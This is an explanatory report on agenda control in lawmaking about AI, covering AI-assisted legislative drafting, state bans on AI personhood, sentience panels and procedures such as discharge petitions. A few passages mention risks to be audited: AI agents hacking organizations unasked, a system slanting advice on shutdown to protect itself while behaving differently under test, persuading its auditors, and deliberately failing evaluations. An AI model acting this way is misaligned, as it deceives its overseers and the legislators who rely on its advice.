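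Neither study tested legislators or their staff. Most people rarely discuss policy with a chatbot, but a committee aide might do it all day, which would give an assistant far more chances to influence them. People who follow politics closely are often the hardest to persuade, though. An assistant used by one committee chair could still matter more than one used by thousands of voters, since the chair can block a bill alone.

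### Whose aims does the system serve?

A slant in an AI system's output could reflect its operator's wishes, an accidental bias, or the system's own aims. The evidence is strongest that operators can steer systems. Velez and colleagues steered their chatbot by changing its instructions. They also cite the chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated topics. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), a chatbot that promoted duty-based ethics made people respond more negatively to a range of policies, while one that promoted utilitarian ethics had no consistent effect on their policy views.

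An operator may also steer a system without meaning to. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models the same voting problem in two logically equivalent wordings. The models chose one option 4.3% of the time under one wording and 68.8% under the other. A staff member's careless phrasing could therefore change the system's recommendation.

There is also good evidence of bias that nobody seems to have asked for, such as the neglect of minority opinions and people who speak mid-debate. This matters more when many offices use the same model, because they may all overlook the same proposal. Twenty clerks will have different blind spots, so one may catch what another missed. The model's errors won't always be identical, though. When Du repeated the exact same request, the recommendation changed in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model.

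When an AI model's voting advice favors some parties, it can be hard to tell whether the developer intended it. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared an AI model's voting advice to Germans with advice based on experts' ratings of the parties. The two agreed for just under 70% of voters. The AI model recommended the far-right AfD much more often than the expert-based advice did, and hardly ever suggested Die Linke or the BSW, two parties on the economic left. The cause could be the training data or values that the developer built in, and the recommendations alone don't show which.

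None of these studies found an AI system steering a public decision toward its own aims. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a system with such aims could persuade the people auditing it, but they didn't test this. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked other organizations showed that AI systems can do serious things nobody asked for. This makes the possibility more worrying, but it isn't evidence that AI systems would try to influence a law.

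An AI assistant might keep recommending weak limits on AI because its developer wants that, because its training data leans that way, or because it is protecting itself. Investigators could change the operator's instructions and see whether the slant changes too. They could also check whether the slant appears on unrelated subjects, as an accidental bias often would, or mainly on questions such as when to shut models down. A slant that was limited to those questions and faded when there were signs of a test would be more worrying, though a developer could have trained the system to behave that way.

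Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect it by sending the same prompts repeatedly and checking whether the responses change. A bad shortlist is harder to detect because each draft on it may be accurate and well written. The auditor would also need to see all ten drafts.

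## Who decides whether rights for AI are considered?

However much AI systems influence lawmakers, they can't introduce bills or vote in any legislature, and they can't sue in their own name. If some of them had interests that the law ought to protect, the question of whether to protect those interests would reach an agenda only if a person, company or campaign group put it there. Until someone does, AI systems by default have no legal status of their own.

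Animals also depend on others to raise the question of their rights. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled five to two that an elephant at the Bronx Zoo had no right to challenge her confinement. The court considered the question only because the Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that seeks legal rights for animals, brought the case. Unlike elephants, AI systems can argue for themselves in fluent English. But companies train them on human writing and can train them to claim or deny having feelings, so their statements about themselves are weak evidence.

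### Three kinds of rights

"Rights for AI" can mean several things, and each would go through different bodies.

| | What it would mean | Who could decide in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personhood | Owning property, signing contracts, suing and being sued | Legislatures, and courts where no law forbids it |
| Protection from mistreatment | Limits on what people may do to an AI system | Legislatures, and companies for their own models |
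| Political rights | Voting or holding office | Legislatures and voters, often by amending a constitution |

An entity can have one kind of legal right without having the others. Corporations are legal persons but can't vote, and cruelty laws protect animals that are legally property. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) argued in its complaint against a Utah law that personhood for one purpose doesn't confer it for any other. Political rights would probably be the hardest to win, since every state except Delaware requires voters to approve amendments to its constitution.

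### How states came to ban AI personhood

Legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 that would rule out AI personhood, declare that AI can't be conscious, or both. By September 2026, four of these states had enacted bans, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). North Dakota's came from Representative Cole Christensen, a Republican, and became law in April 2023 (Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023)). The table shows the other three bans, along with two bills that haven't become law.

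| State | Sponsor (all Republicans) | Votes for and against | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Rep. Tammy Nichols | House 50–17, Senate 30–5 | In force since July 2022 |
| Utah | Rep. Walt Brooks | House 58–11, Senate 19–6 | In force since May 2024 |
| Tennessee | Rep. Michele Reneau and Sen. Mark Pody | House 93–2, Senate 26–6 | Enacted in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Rep. Cody Maynard | House 94–2 | Passed the House in March 2026 |
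| Ohio | Rep. Thaddeus Claggett | None | In a House committee |

The early bans on AI personhood were mostly about rights for animals and nature. Nichols wanted to stop environmental groups from winning legal rights for animals and natural resources, according to the Associated Press' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*, and her bill also covered AI. The Idaho House passed it two days after she introduced it. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) covers eleven categories, including AI, bodies of water, plants and weather. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied the list, as The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) points out.

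This bundling makes the Idaho votes in LegiScan's *ID H0720* (2022) poor evidence of what legislators thought about AI. The same is true of Utah, where the Senate split along party lines and a national environmental group asked the governor for a veto, according to KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*. The Tennessee votes (recorded by FastDemocracy) and the Oklahoma vote are better evidence because those bills were about AI. Legislators there either oppose AI personhood almost unanimously or see no disadvantage in voting against it. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* found almost no organized opposition to the bans in any state, and little input from experts. Democrats propose bans too, including Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky representative who announced one in September 2026 (James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a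 'person'*).

Ohio's bill goes further than most. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient," bar them from marrying, owning property or running a company, and make users and developers responsible for the harm they cause. Claggett chairs the committee considering it, according to Pluribus News' *States want to clarify*, so he can give it a hearing himself. The committee held three hearings in October and November 2025, but the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists no vote. Witnesses had complained that the bill's definition of AI would cover even spellcheck, and Claggett promised amendments. The bill may have stalled because he was still rewriting it or lacked support. It will lapse if it doesn't pass by the end of the year, and Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, thought any AI regulation was unlikely to pass in time.

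### How a ban differs from doing nothing

A state ban on legal personhood for AI changes almost nothing today, because AI systems aren't legal persons in states without a ban either. The ban does affect who could recognize them as legal persons later.

| Who might grant a limited legal status | If there is no law | Under a ban like Utah's |
|---|---|---|
| A court | Possibly, if someone brings a case | Only if it first strikes down the ban |
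| A city or state agency | Possibly, within its powers | No |
| The legislature | By passing a law | By passing a law that also repeals or amends the ban |

A later legislature can repeal these bans on legal status for AI by an ordinary majority, so The Regulatory Review overstates their effect when it argues that they close the question permanently. The legislature would have to pass a bill to grant AI any status anyway, and could repeal the ban in the same bill. But a ban does block the routes that bypass the legislature, such as a local vote. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave a local river legal rights. Three months later, a state representative introduced a bill that would outlaw such rights for rivers, AI and much else.

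A ban on AI personhood therefore gives legislative gatekeepers more power. Without a ban, a committee chair who opposes AI personhood can block a bill but can't stop a judge from ruling on the question. Once a ban passes, the chair can keep it in place by refusing to hold a hearing on repeal. The Nonhuman Rights Project is challenging Utah's law partly on the ground that it violates the separation of powers, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

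None of the bans expires or requires a review. The Regulatory Review suggests that a ban could lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it, so its supporters would have to act to keep it. Alternatively, legislators could be required to reconsider the ban if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the evidence had materially changed. The second version keeps the ban in place during the review, so it is safer for anyone worried that a chair might let the ban lapse, by accident or on purpose. It also gives scientists some influence over the agenda.

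A legislature that bans AI personhood can still protect AI systems from mistreatment, since a cruelty law doesn't have to make those it protects legal persons. Declaring AI systems nonsentient, as Ohio's bill would, makes such a law much harder to justify.

### The case for closing the question early

Sponsors of bans on AI personhood most often say they want to keep companies from blaming their software. Maynard, an Oklahoma lawmaker, used the example of a self-driving car crash and said a ban would mean companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI," according to the Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. The danger would be greatest if an AI system could be held liable but owned almost nothing, because victims could win in court and still collect no money.

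A ban on AI personhood alone doesn't establish who has to pay for harm. After a crash, the carmaker, the software developer and the owner could still blame each other. Ohio's bill assigns responsibility to people and companies, and a legislature could do that without taking a position on AI consciousness.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, warn in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that almost any rights for AI could lead to more, until humans lose power. For example, a company could resist an order to shut down a dangerous model by asserting the model's rights. If AI systems could vote, a company running a million copies could outvote the state of Wyoming. Hoel and Aguirre also think the way developers build current AI systems makes them unlikely to be conscious. They add that any consciousness these systems did have would be the wrong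 kind for personhood, which in their view requires a single subject that lasts over time.

Corporations provide evidence both for and against this slippery slope. They have owned property for centuries and still can't vote. But in the US they have used their legal status to win other rights, including the right to spend unlimited money on independent election campaigning. AI systems with property could do something similar, perhaps more effectively.

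### The case for keeping it open

Legal status could also make AI easier to control. AI Frontiers describes work by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who argue that advanced AI systems might need to own property and sign contracts so that the law can hold them accountable. An AI agent with goals of its own would want money or computing power, and a court could take these away if it broke the law. Whether or not the agent is conscious, this works only if it cares about the penalty and can't escape it. AI Frontiers acknowledges that much more work is needed to find out when those conditions would hold.

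The moral argument is that some future systems might be able to suffer. The Regulatory Review cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI would have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. AI researchers aren't necessarily experts on consciousness, and experts on consciousness disagree about whether it requires a living body. In April 2026 Anthropic published research on structures inside a model that resemble emotions and affect its behavior, but its researchers cautioned that this didn't establish whether the model feels anything.

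Both sides worry about a mistake that would be hard to undo. A legislature that wrongly denies protection could allow suffering on a huge scale, and the victims would have no legal means to object. One that wrongly grants rights could create powerful new property owners who would fight to keep those rights. Repealing a ban is probably easier than taking rights away, which favors waiting before granting broad powers such as owning property. That doesn't justify a permanent ban, though, and it applies much less to protection from mistreatment, which needn't give an AI system any power.

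### Why companies might argue for either side

Companies could gain from AI personhood if it limited their liability, or from talk of AI consciousness if it made their products more appealing. But they could also lose a great deal if the law protected a model's interests, because its developer might not be free to retrain it, delete it or make it work without pay.

A company's position on a ban on AI personhood may have little to do with its view of AI rights. TechNet, a trade group whose members include several leading AI firms, opposed Ohio's bill mainly because its liability rules posed "an existential risk" for developers, according to the Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the bill because of those same rules.

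In Delaware, Norm Ai, which makes AI for legal work, has put a related idea on the agenda. It is leading a partnership with the Secretary of State's office to create a type of company that an AI agent could manage under state supervision, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*. Such a company would be the legal person, not the agent, but Hoel and Aguirre argue that this would give the agent a corporation's rights in practice. The existing bans don't address whether an AI system may run a company.

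The plan's main drafter told Spotlight Delaware that the plan is meant to protect owners from liability for what the AI does. Owners of ordinary companies have similar protection, but those companies' human managers can still be personally liable for wrongdoing. The plan would also exempt many records of the test from Delaware's freedom of information law, so the public might not learn how well the test had worked.

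In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), Norm Ai's chief executive and Delaware's Secretary of State presented the plan together. Four months later, no legislator had introduced the draft bill, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). The bill needs the votes of three-fifths of all members in each chamber, so 17 of the 41 representatives or nine of the 21 senators could block it.

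### Birch's citizens' panels

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed a different way to put such questions on the agenda. The book is about any being that might be sentient, meaning able to feel things such as pain or pleasure. Birch had earlier led a review for the British government of evidence about sentience in octopuses, crabs and related animals, and a 2022 animal welfare law covers them.

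Under Birch's proposal, experts first decide whether a being is a "sentience candidate," meaning that the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility. A panel of randomly chosen citizens then decides which precautions are proportionate. For each one, they ask whether it is acceptable in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than reasonably necessary, and consistent with how society treats similar risks. Birch divides the work this way because experts know more about the evidence but have no special authority over how much people should sacrifice to avoid possibly causing suffering.

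AI makes the experts' job harder. Birch describes a "gaming problem," in which a language model trained on human writing can reproduce the behavior that people treat as a sign of feeling. Experts therefore have to examine the system's internal workings, and they may need the developer's permission to do so.

The experts also control the agenda, because the panel won't consider precautions for a system they have ruled out. If a government appoints only scientists who think consciousness requires a living body, no AI system will qualify. Birch's low threshold helps, because experts who doubt that a system is sentient can still accept it as a candidate, but someone still has to decide which theories are credible.

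Whoever frames the panel's question can also affect the answer. Suppose 40 of 100 panel members want no precautions for a new AI system, 35 want mandatory welfare tests, and 25 want a halt to its development. The 35 prefer no precautions to a halt, and the 25 prefer tests to no precautions. If the panel is asked whether to halt development or take no precautions, it votes 75 to 25 for no precautions. If it is asked whether to require tests or take no precautions, it votes 60 to 40 for tests.

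| Choice offered to the panel | Result |
|---|---|
| No precautions or welfare tests | Tests, 60 to 40 |
| No precautions or a halt | No precautions, 75 to 25 |

A company that wanted no precautions would benefit from the second question and could then announce that three-quarters of the public's representatives had rejected protecting AI. The panel could avoid this if its members were allowed to add options and call their own witnesses.

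Even a well-framed panel would need someone to act on its advice. A 2022 British law created an expert committee on animal sentience and requires ministers to respond to its reports within three months, but they don't have to follow its recommendations or hold a vote on them.

### What AI companies have decided for themselves

Companies can change how they treat their own models without waiting for a panel or a law. Anthropic, which describes its model's moral status as "deeply uncertain," hired a researcher to work on model welfare in 2024. In August 2025 it gave two Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. That November it promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of nearly all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Storing the weights costs little and keeps open the option of doing more for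 the models later.

Anthropic also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they had about future models. Of the examples here, this comes closest to letting an AI system put a matter on an agenda. But Anthropic trained the models it would interview, and it did not promise to act on their answers.

A company can also choose not to consider rights for AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's consumer AI business, argued in August 2025 that developers should avoid building AI that seems conscious, and that work on model welfare was premature and dangerous. One of his concerns was that people would start campaigning for AI rights.

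Inside a company, welfare researchers can take a concern to executives, and directors can ask about it. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could also elect directors who cared about model welfare. But the big developers' published safety frameworks cover severe harm to people and don't make a model's welfare a reason to delay its release. A researcher who suspected that a profitable training method caused suffering would have to persuade the executives who had approved the method.

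## Which procedures resist capture?

A welfare researcher whose managers won't consider a problem needs a way to take it to someone else, as does a legislator whose bill is stuck with a hostile committee chair. Many procedures allow this, but each also gives some agenda control to another person, who may be as easy to capture as the first.

| Safeguard | Agenda power it limits | Who gains power |
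|---|---|---|
| Discharge petition | Gatekeeping | Whoever drafts the petition |
| Single-subject rule | Bundling | Whoever decides what counts as one subject |
| Comparing every pair of options | Order of votes | Whoever lists the options |
| Approval rule, expiry date or trigger | Default | Whoever approves, renews or measures |
| Public petition or citizens' assembly | Gatekeeping and proposal power | Whoever words the question |
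| Separate assessors | Proposal power | Whoever appoints them |

### Forcing a vote

When Member 1 chairs the five-member body under an open rule, Member 1 blocks every bill, so strictness stays at the default of 0. If any three members can force a vote by petition, three of Members 3, 5, 7 and 9 sign one, because all four prefer 5 to 0. Amendments then move the bill to 5, and it passes four to one.

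The chair can try to block the petition by threatening the signers. The petition needs three of those four members, so the chair has to deter two. Member 3 is easy to deter, because moving the law from 0 to 5 brings it only one point closer to Member 3's ideal point, compared with five points for each of the others. If the rules required four signatures, deterring Member 3 would be enough to block the petition.

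The Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2026) describes the delays the US House adds when members try to force a bill out of committee. The bill must first spend 30 legislative days there (roughly, days on which the House meets). After 218 members sign a discharge petition, seven more legislative days must pass before a signer can announce the motion to discharge, and the Speaker then has two to schedule it. Nobody can offer the motion in the last six days of a session. The Clerk publishes the signers' names, so leaders know whom to pressure, and members can withdraw their signatures until the petition reaches 218.

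Leaders do apply pressure. According to exiledpolicy's *The Discharge Petition Process Is a Way to Break the Legislative Logjam*, Rules Committee chair Virginia Foxx wanted Republicans in competitive races, several of whom had signed petitions, to return campaign contributions. Threats work less well on members who are leaving. ABC News reported in *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026) that all 214 Democrats and four lame-duck Republicans signed a petition in November 2026 for a second bill on the Epstein files.

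Discharge petitions used to fail nearly every time. Don Wolfensberger, in The Hill, cites a count of 563 petitions between 1931 and 2002, of which the House adopted 26, though it took up another 42 measures by other means. In the current Congress, six of the eight measures with successful petitions had passed the House by June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How the once-rare ‘discharge petition’ is frustrating House GOP leadership* (2026). This is good evidence that discharge can defeat a gatekeeper in one chamber. Discharge can't force the Senate or the president to act, which is why so few of these measures have become law.

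The procedure's success has also prompted opposition to it. Axios' *Hill Leaders* (2026) reported that Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he would like a higher threshold for many such motions. Any threshold above 218 signatures would let leaders block a bill even when a bare majority was willing to sign a petition for it. Democrats, who relied on petitions in the minority, will write the next House's rules in January, when the procedure will start to cause problems for their own leaders.

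### Who writes the petition?

Members now usually petition for a special rule that they draft themselves, because it lets them decide how the House will debate and amend the bill. The rule can't allow unrelated amendments or bring up more than one bill. But it can limit amendments, so whoever drafts the petition may gain the proposal power that the chair has lost.

In the five-member body, Member 9 could write a petition that brings a limit of 9 to the floor under a closed rule. Members 5 and 7 both prefer 9 to 0, so they would sign if they had no other way around the chair, and the law would move from 0 to 9. Member 9 needs Member 5's signature, so Member 5 can prevent this by refusing to sign unless the petition provides for an open rule. This works only if there is time to circulate another petition.

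House leaders can also take over a successful petition. During the seven-day wait, the Rules Committee may offer its own terms for the same bill, which the petitioners must then accept or vote down. In 2025 a petition to let new parents vote by proxy reached 218 signatures. The House set the petition aside and adopted a weaker arrangement, in which an absent member pairs with a colleague on the opposite side of the vote.

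A discharge petition is most useful against a company that has won over one chair, since the company would then need to persuade enough members not to sign. It offers little protection against a company that has persuaded the median member, or a government that can veto the bill. An AI system that drafts petitions for many offices could also influence which text those offices bring to the floor.

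### Has anyone tried to discharge an AI bill?

There is no known discharge petition for an AI bill. The first eleven petitions on the House Clerk's list cover subjects such as Ukraine, federal labor relations, and a ban on stock trading by members of Congress. None of them mentions AI, and neither do the four that members filed between late June and the end of August 2026.

A bill's title doesn't reliably show what the bill will do, because petitioners often use a bill with a vague title and replace its text later. The Clerk of the House's *Discharge Petition No. 27* (2026) names a bill "to advance responsible policies," which seems to be the vehicle for the second Epstein bill.

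Supporters of AI legislation have instead appealed to the House leaders who control the agenda. On September 16, seven Democrats and three Republicans asked those leaders to act at once, saying that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The day before, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. That same week, a discharge petition on veterans' benefits reached 218 signatures (Roll Call, *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition*, 2026).

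The ten could have tried the same thing. When a committee has approved a bill and the Rules Committee won't schedule it, members can write their own rule and petition for it after seven legislative days. But each petition covers only one bill, and the letter asked for many. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, was still in committee and, because of the August recess, had probably not been there for the 30 legislative days a petition requires. Signers who hoped to negotiate with their leaders may also not have wanted to defy them.

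For some AI bills, a discharge petition would only show that the majority agrees with the gatekeeper. Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, reported weak support for a ban on building data centers, so that bill would probably fail even if a petition forced a vote.

### Guaranteed votes and minority rights

Legislators can also write a guaranteed vote into law. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, 30 senators can force a committee to release a resolution that would overturn a new federal regulation, and opponents can't filibuster the resolution. Congress used the act to cancel more than a dozen regulations in 2017.

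This guarantee of a quick vote favors opponents of strict rules. They could cancel a new AI regulator's rule by majority vote, though the president would have to sign the resolution. Senators who thought a rule was too weak would need 60 votes to pass a bill strengthening it. A fair guarantee would also cover bills that strengthen rules.

Under the procedure for closing American military bases, a commission wrote a list, and the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list. Congress never did in five rounds. This kept members from rescuing their local bases one at a time, but it also gave the commission a closed rule (no amendments) and a default in its favor. Anyone who captured an AI safety commission with the same powers would gain a great deal.

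Some parliaments reserve part of the schedule for smaller groups. In Britain's House of Commons, opposition parties choose the subject on 20 days in each session, though the votes rarely bind the government. In the five-member body, a rule that let any two members put a bill to a vote would allow Members 7 and 9 to bypass the lenient chair. The result would still be 5 under an open rule, but they could get 8 or 9 under a closed rule, so a minority's right to propose is safer when the majority can amend.

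A leader can also remove gatekeepers who might block a proposal. In August 2025, a bill narrowing Colorado's AI law stalled in the state Senate's Appropriations Committee. Democrats had a 4–3 majority there, but one of them, Jeff Bridges, looked like he might vote no. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the bill's sponsor, removed Bridges and gave Democrats a 5–2 majority. Both new members said they would advance the bill, according to KUNC's *Top Senate Democrat shuffles committee to overcome opposition* (2025).

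The bill would have shifted some duties from organizations that use AI to the companies that develop it, but legislators only delayed the existing law. Rodriguez's move weakened a gatekeeper the industry might have relied on, but a leader friendly to the industry could use the same move to weaken a committee investigating it. Fixed committee terms would prevent both moves.

### Rules against bundling

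More than 40 state constitutions limit each bill to one subject. Congress has no such rule for whole bills. The House requires amendments to be relevant to the text they would change, but that rule couldn't have kept the moratorium on state AI laws out of the 2025 budget bill, because a committee added it before the bill reached the floor.

A single-subject rule might have forced a separate House vote on the moratorium, but "one subject" can be very broad. The constitutions of Utah and Idaho have such a rule, yet both states passed bans on legal personhood that covered AI along with nature or animals. The drafters could say the subject was personhood.

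Sponsors can similarly use child safety to put different provisions in one bill. In November 2025, StateScoop's *Congress — again — considers preempting state AI laws* reported a possible plan to combine such preemption with online safety bills. House Republicans later advanced the KIDS Act through committee 28 to 24, with every Democrat opposed. According to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*, the act included rules for AI chatbots, a version of the Kids Online Safety Act and preemption language that Democrats criticized. Its sponsors could plausibly describe all of these provisions as one subject, child safety.

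People also bundle measures to kill a proposal. In *Agenda Democracy*, Carpenter (2023) retells William Riker's account of how Senator Chauncey Depew slowed a popular constitutional amendment for the direct election of senators by attaching federal enforcement of voting rights, which Southern senators would not accept. A relevance rule would probably have allowed the combination, since both parts concerned elections. Carpenter adds that if Depew was sincere, he was widening the agenda by getting the Senate to discuss race. Nobody can tell from the amendment's text whether he meant to do that or to block the proposal.

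These rules also prevent useful trades. Some members might accept preemption only in return for safety duties, while others might accept safety duties only in return for preemption. If the two must pass separately, whichever side concedes first has to trust the other to reciprocate. Courts that enforce the rules can also strike down a law after it passes, so a company could challenge an AI safety law that it had failed to stop in the legislature. Shorter bills do make it easier to check text that an AI system has drafted, since reviewers have fewer unrelated clauses to read.

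### Comparing every option at once

A chair can't exploit the order of votes if members rank all the options on one ballot. A clerk can then use the rankings to work out which option would win each head-to-head contest. In the five-member body, a limit of 5 beats every other limit, so it wins whatever the chair wants.

A majority cycle is harder, because every option loses to some other option. One solution is to pick the option whose worst defeat is the narrowest. For example, suppose the options are again a pause (P), licensing (L) and voluntary rules (V), but the pause group now has 40 members, the licensing group 35 and the voluntary group 25. The licensing group ranks L first, V second and P last.

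| Contest | If everyone is honest | If the licensing group ranks V above L |
|---|---|---|
| P against L | P wins, 65 to 35 | P wins, 65 to 35 |
| L against V | L wins, 75 to 25 | V wins, 60 to 40 |
| V against P | V wins, 60 to 40 | V wins, 60 to 40 |
| Result | P | V |

If everyone votes honestly, P wins because its largest loss in any contest is 20 votes, compared with 30 for L and 50 for V. But the licensing group can make V, its second choice, win by falsely ranking it first.

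A different formula would only change where this problem arises. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that every voting method sometimes lets a voter get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, if at least three options can win, voters may rank them in any order, and the result doesn't depend on chance. The only exception is a method in which one voter always decides the result.

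Two procedures avoid the theorem's result, but each has a drawback. If everyone's preferences have a single peak on the same line, each member can name a number and the body can adopt the median. The member who prefers 9 gains nothing by naming 10, because the median is still 5. But real AI bills rarely fit on one line. Drawing one member's ballot at random also removes any reason to lie, but in the five-member body it would produce a 1 or a 9 two times in five.

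Whoever writes the list of options also keeps some power. Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton proved in 2001 that under any reasonable voting method without a dictator, removing an option that wouldn't have won can sometimes change the result. Comparing every pair of options therefore can't correct a shortlist from which an AI assistant has removed the best draft.

### Storable votes

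Ordinary majority voting does not account for how much members care. Casella (2011), in *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, studied a simple form of storable votes, in which each member gets one regular vote on every proposal and a single bonus vote to use on any one of them. Suppose Members 7 and 9 care deeply about protecting whistleblowers and the other three members are mildly opposed. Under ordinary majority voting, the protection fails by three votes to two. If a bonus vote is worth one regular vote, the protection passes by four to three when Members 7 and 9 use their bonus votes on it and the other three save theirs for other proposals.

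The gains aren't automatic. With an odd number of voters, n, and T proposals, Casella proved that a bonus vote of the right size makes members better off on average if their strongest opinion is intense enough:

(average intensity of strongest opinion) / (average intensity of all opinions) > T(n + 1) / (T(n − 1) + 2)

For five members and three proposals, the right side is 18/14, or about 1.29. If intensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the strongest of three averages 0.75 and the overall average is 0.5. The left side is then 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, so the condition holds.

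Casella found that a chair who puts minor proposals first needn't exhaust opponents' bonus votes, because members can save the bonus for the proposal they care about most, whatever the order. Members may be able to infer from the order where the chair plans to use his own bonus, which can help him a little. In laboratory experiments, people struggled to read such signals, but they tended to use the bonus where they cared most and earned almost exactly what the theory predicted.

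This is good evidence that a bonus vote protects against one kind of manipulation, but it covers only a chair who sets the order of a fixed list of unrelated proposals. A chair who could also add proposals might include several that threatened the same opponent, who couldn't stop them all with one bonus vote.

### Changing the default

If a gatekeeper benefits from delay, a legislature can change what happens during the delay. The US Congress did this for new drugs in 1962. Until then, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Congress then required the agency to approve each drug before sale, so a slow review could no longer let a dangerous drug through.

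The new default gave the agency more power, and the companies later regained some of it. Since 1992 they have paid fees that help fund reviews in return for target deadlines. The program expires every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms of each renewal with the industry before Congress votes. An AI regulator that depended on similar fees might hesitate to reject models from the companies that paid them. An approval rule also lets officials punish a company by not acting on its application, so a company needs some right to a decision and an appeal.

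Expiry dates are meant to make legislators reconsider old laws, but they can also let a gatekeeper end a law by blocking a vote on its renewal. In March 2004 the US Senate voted 52 to 47 to add the renewal of a ban on certain semiautomatic weapons to another bill, which then failed. House leaders never held a vote on renewal, and the ban expired in September. If the five-member body's limit of 5 had an expiry date, the lenient chair could return it to 0 in the same way. Guaranteeing a vote on renewal before the expiry date would prevent this.

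The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI, according to LegiScan's summary. Delay would hurt the AI industry, so companies would have a strong reason to want such a law quickly. But members who liked the construction ban could keep it in place by blocking every safety bill. Someone would also have to decide whether a law was good enough to end the ban.

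A trigger agreed in advance could start a pause on AI development without another vote. This protects the pause from a gatekeeper when it is due to begin, but makes control of the measurement much more valuable. Suppose a pause begins when AI doubles the speed of AI research. If the company measures a 1.9-fold speedup and an outside evaluator measures a 2.1-fold speedup, whoever chooses between the measurements decides whether the pause happens.

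Governments could appoint three evaluators and use the middle figure. If their honest figures were 2.1, 2.2 and 2.4, capturing any one evaluator couldn't bring the middle figure below 2.1. But if their honest figures were 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3, capturing either of the two evaluators with higher figures could lower the middle figure to 1.9, which is enough to prevent the pause. All three evaluators may also depend on data from the same company, or on tests that an AI system could deliberately fail. Treating missing data as a crossed threshold would at least remove the company's reason to withhold it.

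### Petitions and the longer agenda

Carpenter wants political scientists to ask how ordinary people can affect the agenda between elections. He expects agendas to be tightly controlled even in democracies, so he studies petitions, protests, lawsuits and advocacy campaigns as ways to influence them. He argues that researchers should judge these efforts partly by whether they change what people consider possible, which may happen long before any law changes.

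His main example is slavery. Participants in the earlier debate had often assumed that legislatures couldn't or shouldn't interfere with it, but campaigners in Britain, the British West Indies and the United States petitioned them to do so. The US House responded in 1836 with a "gag rule" that set antislavery petitions aside without discussion, and kept some version of it until 1844. In the 1850s the new Republican Party organized around questions that the older parties had kept out of debate.

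By this standard, a petition for an AI pause could succeed without a vote in Congress if legislators came to treat a pause as a normal option. The standard is easy to abuse, since campaigners can claim that almost any defeat changed the debate. Comparing bills, hearings and party platforms before and after a campaign, and checking whether the change appeared first where the campaign was active, would be more convincing. Carpenter also insists on studying conservative and antidemocratic campaigns, which can use the same methods.

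Procedures that are open to anyone are vulnerable to fake submissions. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a federal internet rule in 2017 were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced millions of them, and one college student had generated more than seven million. AI systems now make it easy to word each comment differently. Checking identities helps, although it may discourage people who fear retaliation.

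### Who sets the question for a citizens' assembly?

A citizens' assembly is harder to flood because organizers choose its members by lottery. But it can consider only the question it is given, as with Birch's panels on sentience.

In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator helped set up two citizens' juries, in Coventry and Manchester, on explaining AI decisions. Jurors had to weigh a system's accuracy against how well its decisions could be explained. They tended to put accuracy first in medical cases and cared more about explanations in hiring and criminal justice. The regulator used these findings in its 2020 guidance, so it did respond to the jurors, but on a question it had helped to frame. Asking whether employers should use AI to screen applicants at all could have led to a different result.

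Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen citizens to discuss AI in early 2024, while it held the presidency of the EU's Council. The government chose the subject and received their recommendations. But EU negotiators had already settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could influence later policy but not the Act, the most important decision then on the agenda.

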